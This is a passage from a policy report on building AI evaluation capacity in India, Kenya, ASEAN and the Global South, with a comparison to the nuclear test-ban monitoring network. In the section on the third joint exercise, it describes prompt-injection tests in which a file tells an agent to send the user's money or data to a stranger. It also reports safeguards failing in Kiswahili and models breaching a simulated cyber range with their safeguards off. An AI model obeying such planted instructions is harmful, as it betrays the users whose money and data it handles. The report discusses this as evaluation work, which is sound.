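The opposing view is that India lacks the means to judge those dangers and should concentrate on using AI well. The Government of India's economic survey, in *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, cites limits on capital, computing power and energy, and argues against pursuing scale for its own sake. Aneja (2026), in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty*, also sees India's opportunity as making AI useful rather than building the most advanced model, though she wants the country to measure AI's effects properly and manage its dependence on others.

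These are good reasons not to race to build frontier models, but evaluating one costs far less than training one. By July 2026 the mission had approved 9.3 million hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for 237 projects. One per cent of that would keep a server with eight GPUs running for about 16 months. The largest models need more than one server, but the institute would have enough computing to do serious work. It seems to lack money for staff, a settled remit and experience, and the government could supply the first two fairly quickly.

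Experience will take longer to build, but India can start gaining it without waiting for a law or for access from Anthropic. The institute could download the best open models and test them for hacking ability and for weak safeguards in Indian languages. It could publish its methods and failures, as Britain's institute did in its first year. These tests wouldn't show what Mythos can do, but they would help Indian officials judge American claims about it. They would also give developers some evidence that Indian evaluators can handle a restricted model safely.

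## Kenya in the international joint tests

Kenya, unlike India, belongs to the international network whose members test AI models together. It has been a member since the network began in November 2024 and is the only one from Africa. Kenyan researchers checked Kiswahili answers for one joint test in early 2025 and wrote new tasks for the next one a few months later. But the published reports don't record Kenya running a model in any of the tests. A government would have to do that to check another country's finding.

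### The network

The US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, according to an announcement by NIST, the American standards agency. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, renaming it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and announced that Britain would coordinate the network.

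Since then the members have mostly worked on how to test. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what they agreed on after San Diego. They agreed, among other things, that outsiders should be able to repeat an evaluation, and that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures because safeguards may work differently across them. In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide to best practice. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide's advice on choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's abilities and making results comparable. The guide builds on American guidance, and NIST has said that the San Diego consensus reflected much of its own testing center's work.

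The network still had the same ten members in July. It had published three joint exercises by October 2026, the latest from July 2025.

### Three joint exercises

In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three benchmarks. The American institute ran one of them, a general knowledge test, in 14 languages. The model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, which is one of Kenya's official languages. The report mentions "input" from other members without naming them, so there is no record of a Kenyan role.

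Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025. Its main strand tested whether a model's safeguards hold in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) has a chapter each on Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Singapore ran two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, on its own testing platform, Moonshot, using more than 6,000 translated prompts. An AI model scored the answers and people checked the scores. Kenyan researchers checked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili chapter. The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points. Some answers carried a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions. Britain led a second strand on cybersecurity.

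The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that can use software tools to carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, led by Singapore, and one on cybersecurity, led by Britain. The tools in Singapore's strand only simulated their effects, so an agent could "send" money without moving any.

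That strand used three kinds of task. In the first, the user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passes only if it refuses. In the second, the request is innocent, but a file the agent opens contains an instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The agent has to ignore the instruction and still do the job, since refusing also counts as a failure. The third kind involves a risk the user hasn't noticed. For example, the user asks the agent to post some tweets, one of which contains a password. A safe agent leaves it out or asks first.

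Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools for them. Most of the other tasks came from public benchmarks, and the members had to rewrite some of these because they were designed for chatbots. Kenya also translated the tasks into Kiswahili, checked and analysed the Kiswahili results, and helped analyse the records of the cybersecurity tests. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, supplied the guides for checking answers and led the analysis. France and Korea ran their own variations. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

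The scores are out of date because models have changed so much since 2025. Seah and colleagues were more interested in how to test agents than in how well these ones did. They labelled the models A to D instead of naming them, so a Kenyan ministry couldn't have used their report to decide whether a particular product was safe. The models named in the first two exercises were already public. Kenya has gained experience and some influence over test content from the network, but these exercises gave it no access to a frontier model before release.

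### Kenya's institute and its resources

Kenya joined the network through Philip Thigo, whom President William Ruto appointed special envoy on technology in March 2024. Opoku writes in *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* that Thigo's office sits within the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs. Opoku considers this arrangement deliberate, because the envoy can speak for Kenya abroad and connect those talks with policy at home.

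It is harder to tell which institution the testing team belongs to. A paper by Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) lists one of the Kenyan contributors to the third exercise as a member of the AI Action Lab, which works with the envoy's office. The lab also does a lot of other work. The Office of the Special Envoy on Technology's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) reports that the lab and the Emerging Technologies Institute had just chosen 17 "AI missions" from 40 candidates. Trust and safety was one of several areas, which also included conservation and public services.

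Adan and colleagues say Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but they found no record that it has its own computing power. The institute doesn't seem to have published a budget or a staff count. They estimate that the report on the third exercise has four Kenyan authors, compared with 12 from Singapore and 14 from Australia.

Foreign grants pay for most AI research in Kenya, according to Thiga (2026). Britain has agreed to help plan the Action Lab and the Emerging Technologies Institute, and ACTS's *Kenya-UK partnership on emerging technologies* mentions a possible twinning with the British institute. Twinning could be the quickest way for Kenyan staff to learn to run large tests, but the Kenyan institute would then depend on Britain for training as well.

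Thigo has asked for model access as well as training, saying at a roundtable in February 2026 that African scientists need it for evaluation and safety research, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). In September Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic, days after the company had named the country in a threat report. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a framework for cooperation on responsible AI, research and applications. Joint research could lead to evaluation access, but a general promise to cooperate does not give Kenya a right to test models.

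### Who designs a test and who runs it

Adan and colleagues open their study with Kenya's part in the third exercise and ask what kind of control it gave the country. They divide design authority into two levels. Framework authority covers the rules of a test, such as what counts as harm and how to score it. Content authority covers the tasks, data and languages used in a test under someone else's rules. Kenya's ten tasks gave it content authority, while Singapore kept most of the framework authority and controlled the infrastructure.

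They then ask on what terms evaluators get their resources, whether the test is good enough for its purpose, and whether the evaluators could choose, run, publish and continue their work without anyone's permission. They applied these questions to twelve African projects from between November 2022 and December 2025. The answers produce four arrangements, one of which appears only in the joint exercises:

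| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls the infrastructure | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, wholly or partly | Outsiders | Kenya's two joint exercises, Georgia Tech's medical test, Barcelona's ultrasound study |
| Dependent innovation | African team | Outsiders, or the team used none | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench, Qhala's critique of a medical benchmark, a Rwandan review of AI in universities |
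| Constrained independence | African team | African team, wholly or partly | Sunbird, SAfriSenti, Lelapa |
| Execution without design | Outsiders | The evaluator | EU AI Office in the third joint exercise |

"Extractive" is a harsh word for an exercise that credited Kenyan staff as authors and used their tasks. It better fits the Barcelona study, in which hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans and researchers in Spain designed the method and did all the analysis. The researchers needed only one ordinary graphics card, so hardware costs can't explain why the hospitals took no part in the analysis. Adan and colleagues point instead to a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority.

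Uhura shows the opposite problem. For this study, an African research community translated two benchmarks into six African languages and tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on them. The researchers controlled the design and published freely, but they relied on free credits from OpenAI, where several of them worked. They could see only the models' outputs, and either company could have ended their access.

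Only two projects reached what Adan and colleagues call high independence. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, studied speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu using about 20 hours of high-end GPU time, paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. The SAfriSenti team, at South African universities, labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages and tested models for recognising sentiment. The team used the universities' own computers, some paid cloud services and volunteer labellers.

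Neither project needed a closed model from a frontier developer, because Sunbird trained its own models and SAfriSenti adapted existing ones. Their success is therefore limited evidence about frontier evaluation, where the developer controls the model however good the evaluator's computers are. Even Britain's institute, which led and ran tests in all three joint exercises, lost access to new American models in 2026.

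The classification also depends on some debatable choices. Adan and colleagues treat a charity's grant as under the evaluator's control because the funder can't withdraw it during the funded period. But grants run out, and Kenya's researchers rely heavily on them. The classification gives Lelapa, a South African company that used free computing from Microsoft, partial control of its infrastructure, but gives AfroBench, which relied on credits from Google and OpenAI, none. Lelapa's venture funding gives it some protection, but the difference between the two cases is small. Reclassifying either one wouldn't change the main finding, since both projects had only partial independence.

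Twelve projects are also too few to support a general rule. The researchers started with more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept those with enough public documentation, so less visible work is missing. The link between infrastructure and independence is also partly a matter of definition.

They also compare the projects with AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions for independent evaluators that the AI Evaluator Forum published in 2025. By their account, it calls for evaluators to have at least open-ended query access to the model, and ideally access to its internals. Evaluators also need enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and freedom to decide what to test, which methods to use and how to present the results. In return, they should be open about their methods.

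None of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documents all of these conditions. Few academic evaluations anywhere would, so this is weak evidence about Africa in particular. Sunbird and SAfriSenti came closest and fell short mainly because they lacked money. The joint exercises fell short because Kenya had no independent access to the models and other institutes had set the rules.

### Is it because Kenya is poor?

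If income explained Kenya's position, the richer members of the network should all have designed and run tests. Adan and colleagues checked this by recording each member's part in each exercise. Ten members and three exercises would give 30 records, but the United States sat out the third exercise, which leaves 29:

| Member | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or designed new parts |
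|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Britain | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Canada has no more of a record of running models than Kenya does, although it is a rich country with an AI safety institute. It translated and checked answers in Cantonese and Farsi, wrote the analyses for those languages and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. So income can't be the whole explanation, and the way the network divides the work seems to matter too.

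But Canada is only one counterexample, and countries can end up in the same role for different reasons. Canada could presumably have run models but may have agreed to specialise in languages instead. Kenya may have agreed to the same thing, or may have lacked the staff or computers to do anything else. The reports don't cover how the members settled their roles. They may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so a member with no described role may still have contributed. Seven of the 29 records come from the first exercise and describe no role.

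The price of computing probably wasn't the main obstacle, at least in the second exercise, because the job was small. If the 6,000 or so prompts were spread evenly across ten languages, Kiswahili had about 600. Both models were free to download. Gemma 2 has 27 billion parameters, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a single large GPU. Mistral Large needs several. Running 600 prompts through both would probably have taken less than a day on one rented server. It would also have required someone who knew how to set up the models, and that person may have been harder to find in the few weeks available.

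Other members' roles have grown over time. In the second exercise, France contributed a cybersecurity benchmark, but there is no record that it ran models. Kenya's role in the third exercise was similar. By then, France was running its own variations. Kenya could have taken the same step next, but the network has not yet published a fourth exercise.

### When the automatic scorer can't read the answer well

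In the third exercise, two AI models read the record of what each agent had done and judged whether it had passed. People then checked the same records and disagreed with the AI judges in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge. In most risk categories, the AI judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. One of the judges supported only English, according to its developer.

Errors on that scale can change a conclusion. Suppose an agent passes 50 of the 79 fraud tasks in Kiswahili according to the human checkers, and the judge disagrees with them on 30% of the tasks, or about 24. The agent would appear to pass 74 tasks if every mistake were in its favour, and 26 if every mistake went against it. Real mistakes would partly cancel out, but finding out by how much requires people who can read the Kiswahili answers. Checking those answers was probably Kenya's most important work in the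 exercise, though other work gave it more authority.

Adan and colleagues note that the scoring was worst in the languages of people who had the least control over it. India had no institute in the network, although two of the three languages are Indian. This pattern suggests a link, but Adan and colleagues don't claim that lack of control caused the errors, and the previous exercise is evidence against it. The scorer did worst then in Japanese, with 18.9% disagreement, even though Japan had co-led the exercise and run its own tests. Models have less text to learn from in some languages. A seat on the steering group doesn't change that, but it could let a member insist on checking the scorer in its own language before anyone relies on the scores.

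### Should every member lead a strand?

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test should get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand or category of harm, including its scoring. Participants should also be told in writing how long their access will last, and be free to publish separately and reuse the datasets and tools they helped to build. According to the public record, Kenya's part in the third exercise did not fully meet any of these conditions.

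There is a good case for having only a few skilled institutes run the models. Elicitation takes practice, and using one platform makes results easier to compare. If Kenya and Singapore ran the same tasks and got different scores, the cause might be a translation, a setting or a bug in one of the simulated tools, and someone would have to find it. Keeping fewer copies of the cybersecurity records also reduces the chance of a leak. In an essay for the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued for sharing methods openly but withholding details such as cyber datasets and ways around safeguards.

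Leading a strand also makes more work for everyone else. Singapore's strand had 79 tasks on fraud and 79 on leaks. If both agents attempted all of them in Kiswahili, Kenya's checkers had 316 records to read. If each of the nine participants had led a category of 79 tasks, the checkers would have had 1,422 records. Four people could not check that many well in a few weeks while also designing their own category. Members could shrink the categories or take turns leading, much as chemical weapons laboratories share and rotate their work.

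Direct access looks much easier to grant, and it would probably do more for Kenya. Singapore could still run the whole test, while each member reran the part in its own language and compared the results. Japan and Australia already did something like this in the second exercise. Differences between the results would be a nuisance, but they would expose mistakes that would go unnoticed in a single run. The reruns would also help meet the network's principle that others should be able to repeat an evaluation. The added security risk would be close to zero for an open model, and small for queries to a closed one that is already on sale. Members could limit the most sensitive cybersecurity runs to fewer institutes.

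Fraud would be a sensible first strand for Kenya to lead. The mobile payment service M-Pesa has 34 million customers there, according to Opoku, so Kenyan researchers should be able to find plenty of realistic cases. They would need control over the scoring as well as the tasks.

Someone would have to pay for this between exercises too, or the team would lose its skills before the next one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, argue that poorer countries do so little evaluation mainly because nobody requires or funds it, and that capacity will follow once somebody does. They want the development banks and charities that pay for AI projects to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. They also criticize AI safety institutes for concentrating on frontier models and neglecting systems already in use. For Kenya, evaluating systems already in use and taking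 part in the joint tests could support each other. Testing a clinic's chatbot would give the institute regular work, people who know how to run models and a reason to buy a server.

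## Regional institutes in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America

Neighbouring countries could share an evaluator that none of them would pay for alone. The governments of Southeast Asia have agreed to set up a joint AI safety network, and researchers have proposed an institute for Africa. As far as is publicly known, neither plan had led to a test of a frontier model by early December 2026. A group of states could afford a small shared institute, which might cost about $3 million a year, but funding one wouldn't entitle them to access to a model before its release.

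### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

At a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN (2025) adopted a declaration to establish the ASEAN AI Safety Network. Malaysia chaired the bloc that year and had made the network one of its economic priorities, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network* (2025).

The ASEAN AI Safety Network's job is mostly coordination. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* says the network would support ASEAN's senior digital officials and AI governance working group by pooling expertise, guiding policy and promoting good practice. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) also lists training, research and work with outside partners, including industry. None of these tasks requires testing a model or obliges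 a developer to supply one.

Malaysia will also host the secretariat. Its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said the office would coordinate programmes and organise joint activities. It was expected to open in early 2026, according to The Sun's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*. The region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). But in July ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao (2026), still said in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* that the network "will be formally established within this year". ASEAN doesn't appear to have announced its establishment since then. It also doesn't appear to have published a budget, a staff count or any test results for the network.

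A delay of a few months is ordinary for ASEAN, and some of its joint bodies take much longer to set up. It announced a regional centre for disease outbreaks in 2020, and at their May 2026 summit its leaders still "looked forward to" the centre's establishment (ASEAN, 2026). Other projects have moved faster. The leaders also welcomed progress on a regional cyber emergency team, launched in Singapore in 2024, and the opening of ASEAN's first shared supercomputing facility to all members.

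That facility could be useful to evaluators, but it's hard to tell how useful. ASEAN gives its power as 4.2 petaflops, or 4.2 thousand trillion calculations a second. An H100, a common AI chip, reaches about 0.067 petaflops at the high precision scientists often need and nearly one petaflop at the lower precision typical of AI work. The facility could therefore match about 60 H100s or only about four, depending on which precision ASEAN used. Even four could run a medium-sized open model. Evaluators couldn't run a closed model there however many chips it had, because the model's weights stay on the developer's servers.

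### Could Singapore do the testing?

Although Malaysia has the secretariat, the experienced testers are in Singapore. Singapore's institute is the only one from ASEAN in the international network and has helped lead all three published joint exercises. Singapore is also due to take over the ASEAN chair from the Philippines.

Singapore's government seems interested in common testing. In September 2026 the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that countries need shared rules and testing standards, and perhaps a new international institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026). In June, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption* (Baharudin, 2026) described more commercial plans for the country's ASEAN year, with shared AI tools and easier movement of data across borders for the region's companies.

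Kuala Lumpur could coordinate the members' choice of tests while Singapore runs them, with evaluators seconded from the other countries. This arrangement would be quick to start, and the region would not need a second set of computers. But it would leave authority over the infrastructure with Singapore, whose institute answers to its own government. An Indonesian ministry might trust a Singaporean finding more than an American one, particularly if Indonesians had helped with the test, but it would still need Singapore's permission to repeat the test.

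Singapore's record is also better evidence of its skill in testing models than of its access to them. The models named in the joint exercises were already public, so the exercises don't show that Singapore could obtain an unreleased one for the region.

### Plans and networks in Africa and Latin America

In a 2025 paper on an African agenda for AI safety, Segun and colleagues proposed an African AI safety institute, benchmarks in more than 25 African languages and a yearly forum under the African Union. The union already has an AI strategy for its 55 members, and a 2025 declaration announced a $60 billion fund for infrastructure, talent and companies. A tiny fraction of that fund would pay for an institute, but the money is not yet secured, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't list evaluation among the fund's purposes. Kenya is currently the only African member of the international testing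 network.

Latin America and Europe are partners in the EU-LAC AI and Supercomputing Network, which VUB LSTS's *Learning from Global Majority* (2026) describes as promoting innovation through shared infrastructure. The network could supply an evaluator with computing power, but the evaluator would still need its own staff and mandate.

Latin America has people who know how to examine AI systems. GobLab, at a Chilean university, has assessed more than a dozen public-sector models for bias and transparency since 2021. A laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed the method behind a system that predicted teenage pregnancies in the Argentine province of Salta, and found contaminated training data. Brazil could probably fund a regional institute by itself. Its national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the share for oversight at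 less than 0.5 per cent, which could still be as much as $21 million.

A third effort, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, spans several continents. It launched in Delhi on 20 February 2026. Its founders are Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI in India, ITS Rio in Brazil, the Global Center on AI Governance and the International Innovation Corps. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five opening projects: multilingual benchmarks, a classification of gender-related harms, guidance for government buyers, better evaluation methods, and tests of AI tools for health workers. In May the network announced a report on AI safety in the Global South, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32*.

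At the launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a failure these groups might catch. Speakers of some African languages describe a pregnant woman's waters breaking with words that translate literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that interprets the words literally could miss an emergency, and a laboratory in California might never think to test for this.

None of the five projects covers cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the network consists of researchers rather than governments. Experienced evaluators are scarce. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads one of the founding centres, warned that several AI safety networks were starting at once, including in Africa and China, and urged them to coordinate.

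### What a small institute would cost

Few institutes publish detailed accounts. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of institutes in the international network at $10 million but give no source. In 2024, Canada's government announced C$50 million over five years for its institute, or about US$7 million a year. India's programme gets roughly $0.4 million a year.

Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The median cost of using GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. A real attack could cost more, because the network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access.

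The budget below is for a 20-person institute somewhere cheaper than London or San Francisco. All the figures except the $168 are assumptions.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 12 people at $120,000 each, including benefits | $1,440,000 |
| Other staff | 8 linguists, security officers and administrators at $60,000 | $480,000 |
| Computing | 16 rented GPUs, running all year at $3 an hour each | $420,000 |
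| Model use | 8 models, 60 long cyber runs each at $168, tripled to cover setup and other tests | $242,000 |
| Secure premises | $500,000 of building work spread over five years, plus $250,000 a year for rent and guards | $350,000 |
| Travel and translation | – | $250,000 |
| **Total** | | **$3,182,000** |

Staff account for 60% of the total cost. Spending on model use would have to rise about eightfold to match staff costs, which could happen if evaluators began running far longer tests or repeating each one hundreds of times. Pay could easily rise too, since AI companies want to hire the same people. Doubling the specialists' pay would bring the total to $4.6 million.

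The original budget, split equally among ASEAN's eleven members, comes to about $290,000 each. ASEAN already funds its main secretariat through equal contributions, so the members wouldn't need a new formula. They could also recruit from the whole region, which matters because Laos would struggle to find 12 people who can do this work, whatever it paid.

An institute that spent $168 testing a public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would not repeat the British test, because the public version has its safeguards on. The institute would need the developer's permission, and possibly the American government's, to test without safeguards or before release. Britain's institute has far more money and still did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

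A regional body may have more trouble getting permission than a single country would. ASEAN's members include two American treaty allies, Thailand and the Philippines, as well as close partners of China such as Cambodia. If the institute hires from all eleven countries, the US government will worry about the member it trusts least. The institute could give only a small vetted team access to restricted models, but the governments left out would have to trust what that team reports.

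### Frontier models or systems already in use?

Even $3 million is a lot to spend on evaluating models that a region doesn't build when its governments already use AI to make decisions about people's lives. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Yet they count fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments published over the past decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. In sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia and the Caribbean, they found no fully published audit of a system in use.

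Between 2019 and 2020, the organisation Eticas audited a Latin American government's system that used data on 3.9 million children to score their risk of harm. Its developers had chosen to predict whether a child would enter a protection programme that separates children from their families, because the model could predict that outcome best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, so the model tended to find children like those the agency already knew about.

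The system's headline score, 0.94, measures how well it ranks children across all possible alert levels. At the level that triggered alerts, it caught 73% of the children who were later separated, a shortfall that no test of a frontier model would have revealed. About three in every thousand children were separated. If these rates held across the whole dataset, about 11,700 children would be separated and the system would miss roughly 3,200 of them.

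Galdon Clavell and Magaard have a stake in the matter because Eticas carries out audits and Galdon Clavell is president of an international association of auditors. The commissioning institutions never released the child-welfare report, so readers cannot check its findings. The claim that AI safety institutes are designed to look only at frontier dangers is too broad, since Singapore's 2025 joint test covered fraud in several languages and India's institute funds work on bias and deepfakes. Still, the gap they describe is very large and would remain large even if they had missed several dozen audits.

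The main reply is that some dangers from frontier models cross borders. A criminal who can break into a company for a few hundred dollars can target one in Vientiane as well as one in Texas, and poorly defended networks are easier targets. A biological weapon made with a model's help could start an outbreak that spreads far from where the attacker released it. Auditing its own welfare algorithms would not prepare a government for either threat.

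This is a good argument for someone to test frontier models, but a weaker one for every region to do so, because the benefits of testing cross borders too. When OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that the British institute had found in GPT-5, it protected people in Lagos as well as London. But nobody in London will audit Nigeria's welfare system. A region gains most from its own frontier testing when the leading powers withhold their findings, when its governments don't believe those findings, or when the question concerns a local language or network.

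A small institute should therefore probably put most of its effort into systems already in use and keep a few people on frontier models. In the example budget, four specialists and all model use would cost about $720,000, less than a quarter of the total, excluding any share of computing and premises costs. The specialists could repeat public tests, look for weak safeguards in local languages and tell governments which foreign warnings to act on.

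The two kinds of work also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Eticas assessed a service that uses a language model to advise farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. The developers had checked its advice carefully but had no structured defence against prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack used in the 2025 joint exercise. An evaluator who learns to test a frontier model for this weakness can soon test a farming service for it too.

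### Hosts, neighbours and donors

The country that hosts a regional institute can influence it through appointments, visas and security rules, and the host's foreign policy may affect who is willing to cooperate. On 16 November 2026 Malaysia called for closer work between ASEAN and China on AI governance and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). This is reasonable for a country that trades heavily with China, but an American developer might hesitate to send an unreleased model to an office in Kuala Lumpur. A Singaporean host might reassure the developer but make other members feel that Singapore had too much control.

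Members could reduce these worries by rotating the director's post and barring the host country from vetting staff on its own. They should also let the director publish reports without a vote. ASEAN normally decides by consensus, so if members had to approve each report, any government could block an audit of its own welfare system.

Outside powers are already offering help. In *Keynote Speech for the World AI Conference*, Kao (July 2025) welcomed the launch of a China-ASEAN AI Centre. Japan and ASEAN launched an AI Safety and Security Partnership the day after Malaysia called for closer work with China, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). At a meeting in January, many ASEAN governments said they wanted to avoid "excessive reliance on foreign systems", according to Japan's communications minister, quoted in Tuoi Tre News'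 *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI initiative* (2026). The minister added that they also had strong hopes for deeper cooperation with Japan. Having several rival partners may leave ASEAN freer than having one, if none of them pays for most of the institute.

African and Latin American groups find it harder to avoid dependence because so much of their money comes from abroad. The Global Center on AI Governance, a founder of the Global South network, names Meta, Google and the Gates Foundation among its partners. A network that evaluates Google's models should explain what Google provides, even though the partnership doesn't mean that the center's work is biased. Grants can also be small and short. IDRC's *AI and digital governance* describes a 12-month project on the Global South that has C$134,000 from a Canadian and British aid programme, less than a year's pay for one specialist in the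 example budget.

If one donor covered 40% of the example budget and then left, the institute would lose about $1.3 million a year, enough to pay ten of its twelve specialists. It could cap each donor's share and keep a year's spending in reserve. It should also settle the right to publish before the work begins, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend. The international institution that had funded the system prompted their child-welfare audit, and six years later the full report is still unpublished.

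## The nuclear test ban's data centre, which gives every member the same data

Seismologists in Nairobi or Jakarta can look for a secret nuclear test without asking the United States or China for permission. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size, and a worldwide network of monitoring stations checks for them. An international staff in Vienna collects and analyses the readings and offers all of them to every member. Member governments, not the staff, decide whether anyone has broken the ban, so a member needs its own experts to get much out of the data.

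### From a signal to a bulletin

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs the network, called the International Monitoring System. Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations record very low sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025 the organisation had certified 293 of 321 planned stations, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

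Software at a seismic station continually compares the signal's average strength over a short window with its average over a longer one, and logs an arrival if the ratio passes a set threshold. Many stations are arrays of several instruments, which makes them more sensitive. In theory, sensitivity increases with the square root of the number of instruments, so an array of 16 would be four times as sensitive as one instrument. Kitov (2026) notes in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that the real gain is smaller.

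The treaty plans for 50 primary seismic stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request. The data go to the International Data Centre, which is part of the secretariat in Vienna. Computers there work out which signals at different stations came from the same event and estimate its time, location and size. They send members automatic lists of events after about one, four and six hours, adding data from more stations each time. Analysts then correct the lists and issue a Reviewed Event Bulletin within two days, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*.

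Seismic waves can show that an explosion occurred, but not that it was nuclear. The centre needs to detect radioactive material to confirm that, and the material may take days or weeks to drift to a station, if any escapes at all. Measuring and processing a sample takes at least two more days. Analysts then use weather models to trace the air back to where it might have come from.

Members usually receive all this through a national data centre, often their earthquake institute or radiation agency. The centre logs in through a secure account and can combine the network's data with readings from its own stations. The CTBTO supplies free software for this, called "NDC in a box".

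### Equal data, separate judgements

Article IV of the treaty (CTBTO text) requires the secretariat to give all members "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data". Paragraph 20 of the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* applies the same rule to raw data, processed data and the centre's reports. A member can therefore use the raw data to redo the analysis behind the centre's bulletin.

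Paragraph 18 leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the member states. The centre flags events that appear to be earthquakes or to have other non-nuclear causes. But under paragraph 21 a member can also submit its own screening criteria, and the centre will apply them free of charge and return the results. Paragraph 19 entitles a member to ask for a free expert study of an event.

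Under this unusual arrangement, a country with one good seismologist and no large computer can still decide how to examine the data, because the data centre in Vienna has to run the analysis on request. The African evaluators in Adan and colleagues' study who designed their own tests but borrowed the infrastructure had no right to have their tests run.

### A treaty that isn't in force

This system operates provisionally because the treaty is not yet in force. By August 2025, 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). But it takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed without ratifying, and Russia withdrew its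 ratification in 2023. Until all nine ratify, a preparatory commission of the signatories runs the network, and the secretariat gives signatories the access that the treaty would give full parties.

The secretariat had 340 staff from 92 countries in July 2025 and a 2025 budget of $139 million. Signatories have contributed about $3.1 billion since 1997. The treaty divides the costs using the United Nations' budget scale, adjusted for differences in membership. The poorest states pay 0.001%, or about $1,400 a year. In the ASEAN example, splitting the costs of the 20-person institute equally would have meant about $290,000 per member.

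Small states' low fees depend on large payments from big states. On the current UN scale, the United States and China together pay more than two-fifths of the total. The United States had not yet paid its 2026 contribution when the German research institute SWP published *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* in August 2026.

### Eight states without the bomb

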